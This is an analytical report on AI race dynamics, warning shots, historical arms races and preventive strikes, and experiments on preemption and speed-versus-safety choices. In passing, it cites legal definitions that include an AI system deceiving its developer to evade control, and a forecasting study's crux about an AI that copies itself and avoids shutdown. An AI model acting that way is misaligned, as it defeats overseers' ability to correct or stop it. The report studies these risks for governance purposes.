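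The claim that people find a threat already under way worse than a future one is therefore most plausible for a programme that has visibly begun but has not yet done its damage. It is less plausible for an accident that is over, because attention moves on, and it may even be wrong for a threshold that a rival has crossed unnoticed. *Prototypical prospection* cites an experiment in which people thought that both winning and losing a coin toss were more likely in the future than in the past. Both can't be more likely, but someone with this bias might worry more about a rival's success next year than about an equally probable success last month. None of these studies put people in charge of an AI company or a government, where staff can compare the two possibilities directly.

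### Why safety measures arrive late

Safety funding and rules tend to come after accidents, partly because a company that is careful alone may lose customers to its rivals. A serious accident can put every company under the same pressure from customers and regulators, so each loses less business to its rivals by being careful.

Waiting for an accident is also defensible, because early rules may be bad ones. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act too early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, calls this the "evidence dilemma". A United Nations scientific panel described much the same choice in July 2026, according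 to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

Whether to act now or wait depends partly on how much harm a dangerous system would do before society recognized the danger. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a new kind of AI system will do harm worth 100, and that a safeguard costing 10 would prevent all of it. Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs nothing if the system turns out to be harmless. If it is dangerous, society suffers some of the harm before recognizing the danger, and then pays for the safeguard. Waiting costs less on average only if that early harm is below 30. If an early safeguard would be badly designed and have only a 50 percent chance of working, the limit rises to 80.

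Some measures are useless unless they are taken in advance. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Better security won't recover weights that a rival has already stolen, either. After a release or theft, nearly all the harm of 100 may follow whatever anyone does, so even the badly designed safeguard is worth having beforehand.

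Other measures may benefit from delay. Some rules base a model's safety requirements on the computing power used to train it. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, which may make those rules less effective. But a major law usually takes years to draft and put into force, while the best systems improve from month to month. A government that starts writing a law only after an accident may finish it several generations of models later.

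Legal definitions can cause the same delay. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that most policy definitions of an AI incident, including those of the EU's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, require actual harm. California's SB 53 is broader and counts some events that only raise the risk of harm, such as an AI system deceiving its developer to evade control. But it counts the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured. New York has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of New York's law referred to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

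### Whether a warning incident would help

Many people who work on AI governance hope for a "warning shot", an incident that does limited harm but persuades governments to prevent something worse. Tan predicts that small disasters won't slow the race, and other writers doubt that people would recognize the warning.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster serves as a warning only to people who already understand what it would mean. A near-miss is especially easy to dismiss, because nothing bad happened that time. A comment on that piece calls the idea circular, since people who say they are waiting for a warning shot are waiting for whatever will convince them.

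Sceptics might also change their minds only slightly. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The evidence that mattered most to their disagreement was whether evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. A 1 percent chance of extinction could justify a great deal of spending, but people who hold that estimate may not feel any urgency.

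*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would come from a weaker system and people could draw the wrong lesson. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that they needed to develop defensive AI even faster, which would speed up the race.

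The supplement also argues that developers would probably not learn enough from an accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable cause and redesign it. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Even COVID did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic. The attacks of 11 September 2001 did lead to drastic action, including the invasion of Iraq, a country largely unconnected with them whose government some US officials already wanted to overthrow. The supplement concludes from this that supporters of a halt to superintelligence should prepare a plan now, in case an incident makes a halt possible.

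*Warning shots*, a more hopeful post, argues that these historical comparisons mislead. Politicians could usually risk waiting for a first disaster because they expected to survive it. If they come to believe that a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, they have a reason to act without waiting for one.

Governments and companies have sometimes acted on what a model can do, before it has done any harm. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their ability to carry out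 cyberattacks. These steps are evidence that action does not always require a disaster, but they were modest, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

Even supporters of stronger rules may set a high standard of proof. In a passage quoted in *Preparing for a warning shot*, Amodei says much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Test results might meet that standard, but only if governments decide in advance which results are enough. IST's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) describes a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI systems and reporting them to policymakers.

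*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives examples of rules in other industries that already take effect before anyone is hurt. International aviation rules require investigators to study near-misses without assigning blame, and banking rules treat near-misses as information about risk. EU financial rules add together computer failures with the same underlying cause, so several small ones can count as a serious incident. An AI company would have an extra reason to keep quiet about a near-miss, because an honest report could show competitors how far its research had advanced.

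## The historical record: bomb races, missile gaps and preventive strikes

Leaders have often had to guess how close a rival was to attacking or to finishing a new weapon. In older cases, historians can check those guesses against the rival's archives and ask whether the guesses made anyone act sooner.

### The mobilizations of 1914

In 1914, each of Europe's great powers had a plan for calling up its reservists and sending them to the frontier by train, and each expected to suffer if it started days after its enemies. Germany had the least time to spare because it planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia, which had longer distances to cover, could bring its full army west. The plan also required German troops to attack the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilizing, so for Germany mobilizing was nearly the same as going to war.

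Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia had begun secret preparations two days earlier, and German intelligence soon noticed. On 30 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded the Tsar that war was coming anyway and that Russia must not mobilize late. The Tsar ordered general mobilization, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Each government was right that the other was preparing for war. The Russian army could have stayed behind its own border for weeks after mobilizing, but the German plan left no time to find out whether it would.

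The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that railway schedules forced statesmen to act as they did in 1914. In the 1980s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera added that generals and politicians greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, which made them mobilize early and in secret. One episode from 1 August 1914 fits this view. After a mistaken report that Britain might keep France neutral, the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east, but his chief of staff replied that it was impossible. The general who ran the army's railways later wrote a book to show that it could have been done.

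Marc Trachtenberg disagreed in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990). In his account, the statesmen chose general mobilization knowing that it would bring war. They could also stop the process. On the evening of 29 July, the Tsar cancelled an order for general mobilization after a telegram from the Kaiser, and he reissued it the next day.

German leaders had a preventive motive as well. They expected Russia to complete a large rearmament programme by about 1917, and some generals preferred to fight before then. The schedules help explain the haste of the last few days, but they explain less well why Germany had risked a European war in early July by promising to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia.

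### The race against a German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had a military research programme within a year. Physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States knew how able their former colleagues were, had little news of their progress, and assumed Germany was ahead.

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use the American race against Germany for the atomic bomb as an example of a mistaken sprint, a rush to build a weapon because of a rival's imagined lead. In June 1942, Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and materials. That same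 summer, the US Army took charge of the American effort, which became the Manhattan Project.

Late in 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left because the original reason for the work no longer applied, but almost none of his colleagues followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan, officials were thinking about their future dealings with the Soviet Union, and many of the scientists wanted to know whether the bomb would work.

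Belfield and Ruhl don't blame the scientists for pressing ahead in 1942 with so little information. But they argue that better intelligence could have saved a lot of money (the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP in 1944) and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons. The American rush to build the bomb also helped the next competitor, because Soviet spies could steal its results.

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In 1948, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. During the four years in which only the United States had nuclear weapons, some Americans called for a preventive war, but no president adopted the idea. This is some evidence against Burdette and Demelash's suggestion that a country with a monopoly on AGI would be the one most likely to attack. The parallel is loose,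 though, because the United States had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and a rival that seems five years from success creates little urgency.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Americans now knew that a Soviet rocket could reach them, but not how many would be built. In August 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962.

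The Soviet Union had hardly any intercontinental missiles. Belfield and Ruhl quote the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who says the 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. The declassified text of that September's estimate instead gives 10 to 25 launchers, but even the upper figure is a twentieth of the earlier forecast.

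The forecast had estimated what Soviet factories could produce if their government ordered it. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. In fact, the first Soviet ICBM was so large and slow to prepare that the government deployed only a few and waited for a better design.

The United States had begun its ICBM programme years before Sputnik, but the scare sped it up. According to Belfield and Ruhl, officials sidelined the doubts of the US Army and Navy, and the sprint hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. President Eisenhower had seen photographs from spy planes and resisted some demands for more weapons, but he couldn't calm the public without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His defense secretary told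 reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration still went on to order about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

In both cases the Americans acted earlier because they greatly overestimated a threat, and the programme continued after the mistake was discovered. Belfield and Ruhl chose these cases to make that point, so we can't use them to estimate how often such fears are wrong. Belfield and Ruhl accept that some sprints are justified, and that even a mistaken one may do little harm.

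### Osirak and Syria

States have also tried to stop a rival's weapon programme by force. The first target was a plant in German-occupied Norway that produced heavy water for reactor experiments. As Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts, a British commando raid failed in 1942, Allied bombers set production back by a few months in November 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the heavy water in 1944. At least the last two attacks came after Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war.

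In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. Israel struck when it did because it expected Iraq to fuel the reactor within months, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

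The threat was probably more distant than Begin believed. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the raid substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was not well equipped to make plutonium. The reactor was also open to international inspectors, who would have made it harder for Iraq to divert material.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on Iraqi sources, reaches a more mixed verdict. The raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Despite great inefficiency, that programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb ten years later. Whether the attack gained Israel any time therefore depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done with an intact reactor, and he might have ordered a weapons programme anyway.

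The attack did make Iraq's work harder to find. Fuhrmann notes that some Iraqi nuclear plants escaped American bombs in the 1991 Gulf War partly because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. The policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* draws on such evidence to warn that a strike can halt a programme temporarily but can also drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

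Syria offers the strongest evidence for preventive attack. In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building in secret with North Korean help. As at Osirak, Israel struck before the reactor began operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, few governments objected, and nobody has found evidence of a serious attempt to rebuild. But Syria would have had trouble starting again, because it had one vital site, depended on foreign help, and fell into civil war less than four years later.

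### How the red line moved in Iran

For years, Israeli leaders named steps that Iran must not take, and Iran then took them. *Red Lines in the Sand*, by the political scientist Graham Allison in Foreign Policy, traces the pattern up to 2012. The table adds what Israeli and American leaders have since treated as grounds for attack.

| Date | Who | Stated red line or ground for attack |
|---|---|---|
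| 2004 | Israel | The technical ability to run a uranium enrichment plant |
| 2006 | Israel | Enrichment with more than a limited number of centrifuge cascades |
| 2012 | Israel | Enough 20 percent enriched uranium for one bomb after further enrichment |
| Early 2020s | Israel | Starting to build a bomb |
| June 2025 | Israel | The ability to build a bomb within months or a year |
| February 2026 | United States | Attempts to rebuild the nuclear programme, and long-range missiles |
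| September 2026 | United States | Activity at a tunnel complex whose purpose is unknown |

Until 2025 the line mostly moved later. The entry for the early 2020s comes from an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, which said Israel would probably hold off as long as Iran was not building a weapon. There was also pressure to strike sooner. In November 2011 the defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that within nine months Iran would probably reach a "zone of immunity", with too many centrifuges and sites for an attack to stop it. The Forward noted that 17 months then passed without an attack. A closing window is a reason to strike, but an attack on Iran also looked expensive and might have failed.

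#### The attack of June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and missile factories, and the United States joined nine days later by bombing three nuclear complexes. Netanyahu (2025) said in *Operation Rising Lion*, the speech announcing the attack, that Iran had taken new steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a weapon in a year or "within a few months".

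The annual US intelligence assessment that March found that Iran's supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, according to Tollast (2025), *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*. But US intelligence also thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months if it chose to, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. So the two governments roughly agreed on Iran's ability to build a bomb but disagreed about whether it was trying to.

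By the definitions used here, the attack was preventive, although Israel called it preemptive. It was probably easier to carry out than it would have been in 2012. In the same speech, Netanyahu said Israel had crushed or weakened Hamas and Hezbollah, Iran's allies on Israel's borders, which left Iran with fewer ways to retaliate.

#### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In a statement printed in Fortune's *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026), President Trump accused Iran of trying to rebuild its nuclear programme and developing missiles that could soon reach America. A few days later, he said Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump says Iran was two weeks away from nuclear weapon* (2026) reported.

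Neither the written nor the spoken testimony of the president's own intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, supported the claim that Iran was two weeks from a bomb. In written testimony quoted by Hall and Schneid (2026), she said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the strikes of 2025. She was less definite when she spoke to senators. According to Al-Monitor (2026), she told them that Iran had been "trying to recover" from the damage and still intended to rebuild.

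Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a strictly preemptive reason for the U.S. attack on Iran. He said the government knew that Israel was about to attack, that Iran would respond by hitting American forces, and that waiting for Iran to do so would mean more casualties (Michigan Public, *President Trump shares a new reason why the U.S. attacked Iran*, 2026). Officials later told reporters that Israel had not forced the decision, according to Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026).

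Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* points out that Rubio's argument depends on predicting both that Israel would attack and that Iran would then respond against the United States. It also objects that the United States and Israel had planned the operation together for months. The United States could have removed the danger by persuading Israel to wait. So in a race with more than two competitors, a state can cite an attack it helped bring about as its reason for striking first.

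#### How much delay the attacks achieved

Estimates of how far the June 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months in a leaked military assessment, to one to two years in a Pentagon statement, to decades in a claim by Trump (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). US intelligence later judged that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months, according to The Straits Times. That estimate had not changed two months into the 2026 war, partly because American aircraft had concentrated on other targets.

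These figures estimate how long Iran would take to build a bomb after deciding to do so. They may understate Iran's losses, because Israel also killed many of its leading nuclear scientists. But six months is a small gain from the largest attack ever on a nuclear programme. Iran's missile force shows how quickly a state can recover. One former US official says Iran fully rebuilt it between the two wars, and by November 2026 Iran again had more than half its pre-war stock, according to the Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*.

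The attacks also ended most outside monitoring of the programme. International inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 they still could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. They still do not know the plant's exact location.

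Iran has since accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' findings as cover for attacks. The accusation may be self-serving, but any government that expects inspection reports to help an enemy choose targets or justify a strike has a reason to keep inspectors out. A plan to calm an AI race with outside evaluators would have to address this incentive.

Now that it can see less, the United States has begun to react to weaker signs, such as those at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Gulf News' *Pentagon exploring options for Iran’s deepest nuclear sites* cites satellite analysis showing more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier period, although the continuing work suggests that the site can't yet enrich uranium. In September, Trump said the United States might hit the site "very soon" if anything was going on there, according to ABP Live's *'We May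 Hit Pickaxe Very Soon'*.

The halls lie at least 100 metres down, and Croucher reports that the heaviest American bunker-busting bomb penetrates about 60 metres. Iran digs deeper because it expects another attack. As with the AI defences that Mueller lists, the digging gives the United States a reason to attack before Iran finishes.

### How rare preemptive wars are

Cases like these make preemption seem more common than it is. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) examined 67 interstate wars since 1816 and found only three that began mainly because one side expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even in those three, the attackers had other motives.

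Preventive motives are much more common. Both kinds of war together account for about a fifth to a third of major wars since the Napoleonic era, depending on how researchers classify each case.

Bargaining theory offers an explanation for Reiter's result. An advantage from striking first causes a war by itself only if it exceeds the losses from fighting, which is unusual. But Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* adds that smaller advantages still matter. Suppose two equally strong sides dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Each expects 40 from a war, so any division that gives both at least 40 will keep the peace. If striking first adds 8 to a side's expected gain, each now demands at least 48, and the range of acceptable divisions shrinks from 20 points to 4. They can still agree, but a modest misjudgement of the other's strength is now enough to cause a war. Reiter's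 count leaves out wars to which a first-mover advantage contributed in this way.

### When states attack nuclear programmes, and when they hold back

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A history of violent conflict between the two states was one of the strongest predictors of attacking or considering an attack. Other researchers have since reproduced that result from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

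Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states. They conclude that governments will accept major consequences if the threat seems serious enough. This supports the concern that a government might fear a rival's AI programme enough to attack it despite the obvious dangers.

Individual decisions look more cautious. Fuhrmann's survey includes many plans that governments dropped. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because it feared condemnation. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex. Its defense secretary, William Perry, later said the government had been prepared to risk a war. A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for some years. The expected consequences did matter in both cases, though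 they may do more to stop a government from carrying out an attack than from considering one.

American deliberations over China's nuclear program are the closest historical match for the present rivalry. In the early 1960s, Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would transform the balance of power in Asia. Officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs and even using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In 1963 an American envoy raised the program with Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. State Department planners argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change less than people feared, and that an attack might miss facilities the United States had not found. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

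US intelligence misjudged the timing and technology of China's first nuclear test. In August 1964 analysts thought a test unlikely before the end of the year, but China carried one out in October. The device contained enriched uranium rather than the plutonium they had expected, so an attack based on US intelligence might have hit the wrong plants. China did not behave as recklessly as Kennedy had feared, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

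Restraint had a downside, since China, Pakistan and North Korea all now have nuclear weapons, though none has used one in war. Nobody knows whether attacks would have prevented those arsenals or, as in Iraq, produced more determined and better-hidden programmes.

### What the record leaves out

Governments choose which programmes to attack, and this can make attacks look more effective than they are. Suppose that half of all weapons programmes depend on a single plant and half on many sites. Suppose also that a strike has an 80 percent chance of stopping a programme with one plant and a 20 percent chance of stopping one with many sites. If governments attack only the programmes with one plant, the historical success rate will be about 80 percent, although an attack on a programme chosen at random would succeed half the time. Iraq and Syria each had one main site when Israel attacked them,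 while the American and Chinese AI industries are spread over far more.

The record may also omit states that gave up a weapons programme because they feared an attack, so the threat of attack could work better than the record suggests. But if governments kept some close calls secret, preemption was a greater danger than Reiter's three wars imply.

The record also contains little evidence about attacks on powerful states. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the much longer list of attacks on weaker countries is a poor guide to what either would do about the other's AI programme.

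AI programmes differ from nuclear ones in what an attack could destroy. Highly enriched uranium takes years to produce, and a state that loses its stock has to start again. A developer can copy a trained model to another site in hours, and the copy would survive an attack on the original data centre. The attack would mostly destroy chips, which are expensive and slow to replace, as centrifuges are, but the developer would keep the model and most of its research. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector quoted by The Straits Times, says of Iran that bombs can't destroy knowledge, but killing experienced people can destroy know-how.

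AI progress is also harder to verify than nuclear progress. Even after years of close inspection, official estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb ranged from two weeks to a year, and nobody inspects AI programmes that closely. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, cited by Belfield and Ruhl, warns that a country could fake an AI advance fairly easily and lead others to chase a capability that doesn't exist, as Khrushchev did with missiles. Commercial competition offsets this a little because anyone can test a model once a company has released it. The uncertainty is therefore mostly about what developers have built but not yet shown.

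Belfield and Ruhl argued that the United States did not need to panic about AI because it and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. That argument is weaker now that the American lead is a matter of months on most measures. An accurate view of the rival would therefore calm Washington less than it would have in 1961.

Finally, governments ran all these weapons programmes, and a president could start, slow or end them. Private companies lead in AI. They need revenue, compete with others in the same country, and decide for themselves when a model is ready. A government that learnt its rival was further behind than it had feared could cancel an order for missiles, but its AI companies would still be competing with each other.

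## Experiments with people, war games and language models

Historical crises differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a government acted when it did. Experimenters can repeat the same contest and change one rule at a time. Most have used volunteers playing for money, but some have put experts in the role of governments, and a few have recently used language models as players.

### Racing for a prize

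Preemption models predict that people will act earlier when they have rivals. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), in *Preemption Games*, tested this with an investment whose value rose and fell at random and could disappear at random. The first person to invest received the current value minus a private cost, and the others got nothing. Competition drastically lowered the value at which someone invested, and the person with the lowest cost usually invested first.

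In the working-paper version of *Preemption Games*, researchers randomly matched 72 participants into 600 groups of three. Participants who invested alone changed their timing when the researchers altered how the value moved, but those with rivals hardly changed theirs. In Weeds' model, a firm without a rival has good reason to wait longer when the future is more uncertain. Competition seems to have removed that caution in the laboratory, as the theory predicts.

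People wait much longer in the centipede game than theory predicts, which is that the first player will stop immediately. In the basic version in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), the first player could take 40 cents and leave the other player 10, or pass. Each pass doubled both amounts and gave the other player the choice. Of 662 games, only 37 ended at the first move, and in 23 nobody took the larger share.

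A first player who passes gets 20 cents if the other takes the money next, but can take $1.60 if the other passes too. Passing is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the other will also pass. McKelvey and Palfrey explain the results by supposing that players think a few of their opponents may be altruists. Selfish players then have a reason to imitate altruists early on, and to take the money more often as it grows. EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics, adds that some players may make mistakes or try things out.

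Players end the game earlier when the sums are larger and when they have had practice. When McKelvey and Palfrey quadrupled the amounts, 15 percent of games ended at the first move, compared with 7 percent in the basic version. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the experiment over ten rounds, and play moved towards ending at the first move somewhat faster than in the original. Experiments with small stakes and inexperienced players may therefore understate how early people would act when the stakes are higher.

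The payoffs probably explain much of the difference between the investment and centipede experiments. An investor who came second got nothing, whereas a centipede player whose partner took the money still got a fifth of it. The payoff for coming second mattered in the same way in the AI deployment example.

### Striking out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which fear was the only reason to attack. According to Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular account of the study, each of two players could press a red button. Pressing it took 100 points from the player and 1,000 from the opponent, and disabled the opponent's button. If neither player attacked, both received 1,500 points, the best result either could get. A significant proportion of participants attacked anyway.

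Suppose each player is equally likely to be first when both try to press the button. Pressing it is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other player will try is above 18 percent. As in the worked example at the start, there is one equilibrium in which both players wait and another in which both attack, so we can't predict from theory alone which will happen. In the thesis *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic argues that the presence of a threat alone can lead people to pay for protection, even when it is unreasonable to expect an attack.

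*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) used the game with 176 participants to separate fear from spite, and found that only fear led to attacks. Participants were no more likely to attack a member of another group than one of their own. However, the researchers had created these groups for the experiment, whereas governments have histories with each other. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a violent history was one of the best predictors of attacks on nuclear programmes.

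In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied a contest of many rounds in which either player can "deactivate" the other at any point. The deactivated player loses all past earnings and most future ones and can no longer strike back. By comparing four versions, they found that participants strongly feared others would attack out of pure nastiness, though they did not do so themselves. Trust between the players made them considerably less hostile. The players misjudged each other's motives but were still in danger, because a frightened opponent can attack too.

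Players in these games lost, at most, some of the money they could have earned. A leader deciding whether to bomb another country risks much more, both by waiting and by attacking in error, so it is unclear whether higher stakes would produce more attacks or fewer.

### Bargaining while power shifts

Preventive war has a different cause, the commitment problem. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested this explanation with people who repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed.

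The prospect of meeting again usually helps people cooperate, because they can punish cheating later. Tingley's model predicts that it makes cooperation harder when power is shifting. The more the future matters, the more the declining side loses by letting its rival grow stronger, and the less an immediate payment can make up for that loss. The results broadly supported this prediction.

*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) found that participants chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important, because the outcome of a fight also affects both sides' later positions. This suggests that leaders will be more willing to fight over AGI if they believe that whoever controls it will keep its benefits for decades.

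Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, examined what could stop a declining player from attacking a rising one. The rising player made an offer in each of two stages, and the declining player either accepted it or fought. Between the stages, the rising player became more likely to win a fight. Players fought less often when this shift was smaller and when the rising player could commit in advance, much as Fearon and Powell would predict. Under some conditions, making war expensive almost eliminated it.

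The researchers chose how large the shift in power would be, but governments have to guess how much AGI would change the balance of power. They could therefore also fight over a shift that was never going to happen.

### Choosing between speed and safety

In the most direct laboratory test of an AI race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, "Safe" development moved a company forward one step, while "Unsafe" development moved it 1.5 steps and brought a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

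The company in front at the end won 100 points, and companies that tied shared the prize. But a winner that had chosen Unsafe could lose all its points in a setback. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

These rules create a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, it wins outright and expects about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

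Participants often chose Unsafe, and raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference. Their willingness to gamble in a separate test did not matter either. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the opposite predictions. They later added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which people chose Unsafe somewhat more often than in the other two.

They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. However, in an alternative analysis that allows for some pairs taking more risks throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, which could be due to chance.

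The finding in the paper's title is even less well supported. When both companies had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again.

People who were behind may also have had a simpler reason to take risks. Only winners and companies that tied could suffer a setback, so a participant with no hope of catching up could collect the extra points for Unsafe development without risking one. A real developer that is behind can still cause an accident, as can one in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

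The experiment can't show whether fear of a shared catastrophe slows a race, because a setback never harmed the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which people gradually adopt whichever strategy earns more. In it, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 90 percent is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent, while at 60 percent it is better to start with Unsafe and then copy. So companies that copy each other can stay safe or stay reckless, depending on how the first one behaves.

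### Experts playing governments and companies

Since 2019, a group of academics has run Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that six years of play support the fear that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The people who ran 43 of the games recall that players repeatedly negotiated international agreements but found them hard to sustain.

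These conclusions rest on the organisers' recollections, not on a systematic count of what the teams did. The game is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Its rules put the players in a race from the beginning, so it can suggest how people behave in a race but not whether they would start one.

The organisers of such games also decide what follows from the players' choices. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The export ban is evidence about what experts might do under pressure, but the greater risk of invasion reflects only what the moderator expected.

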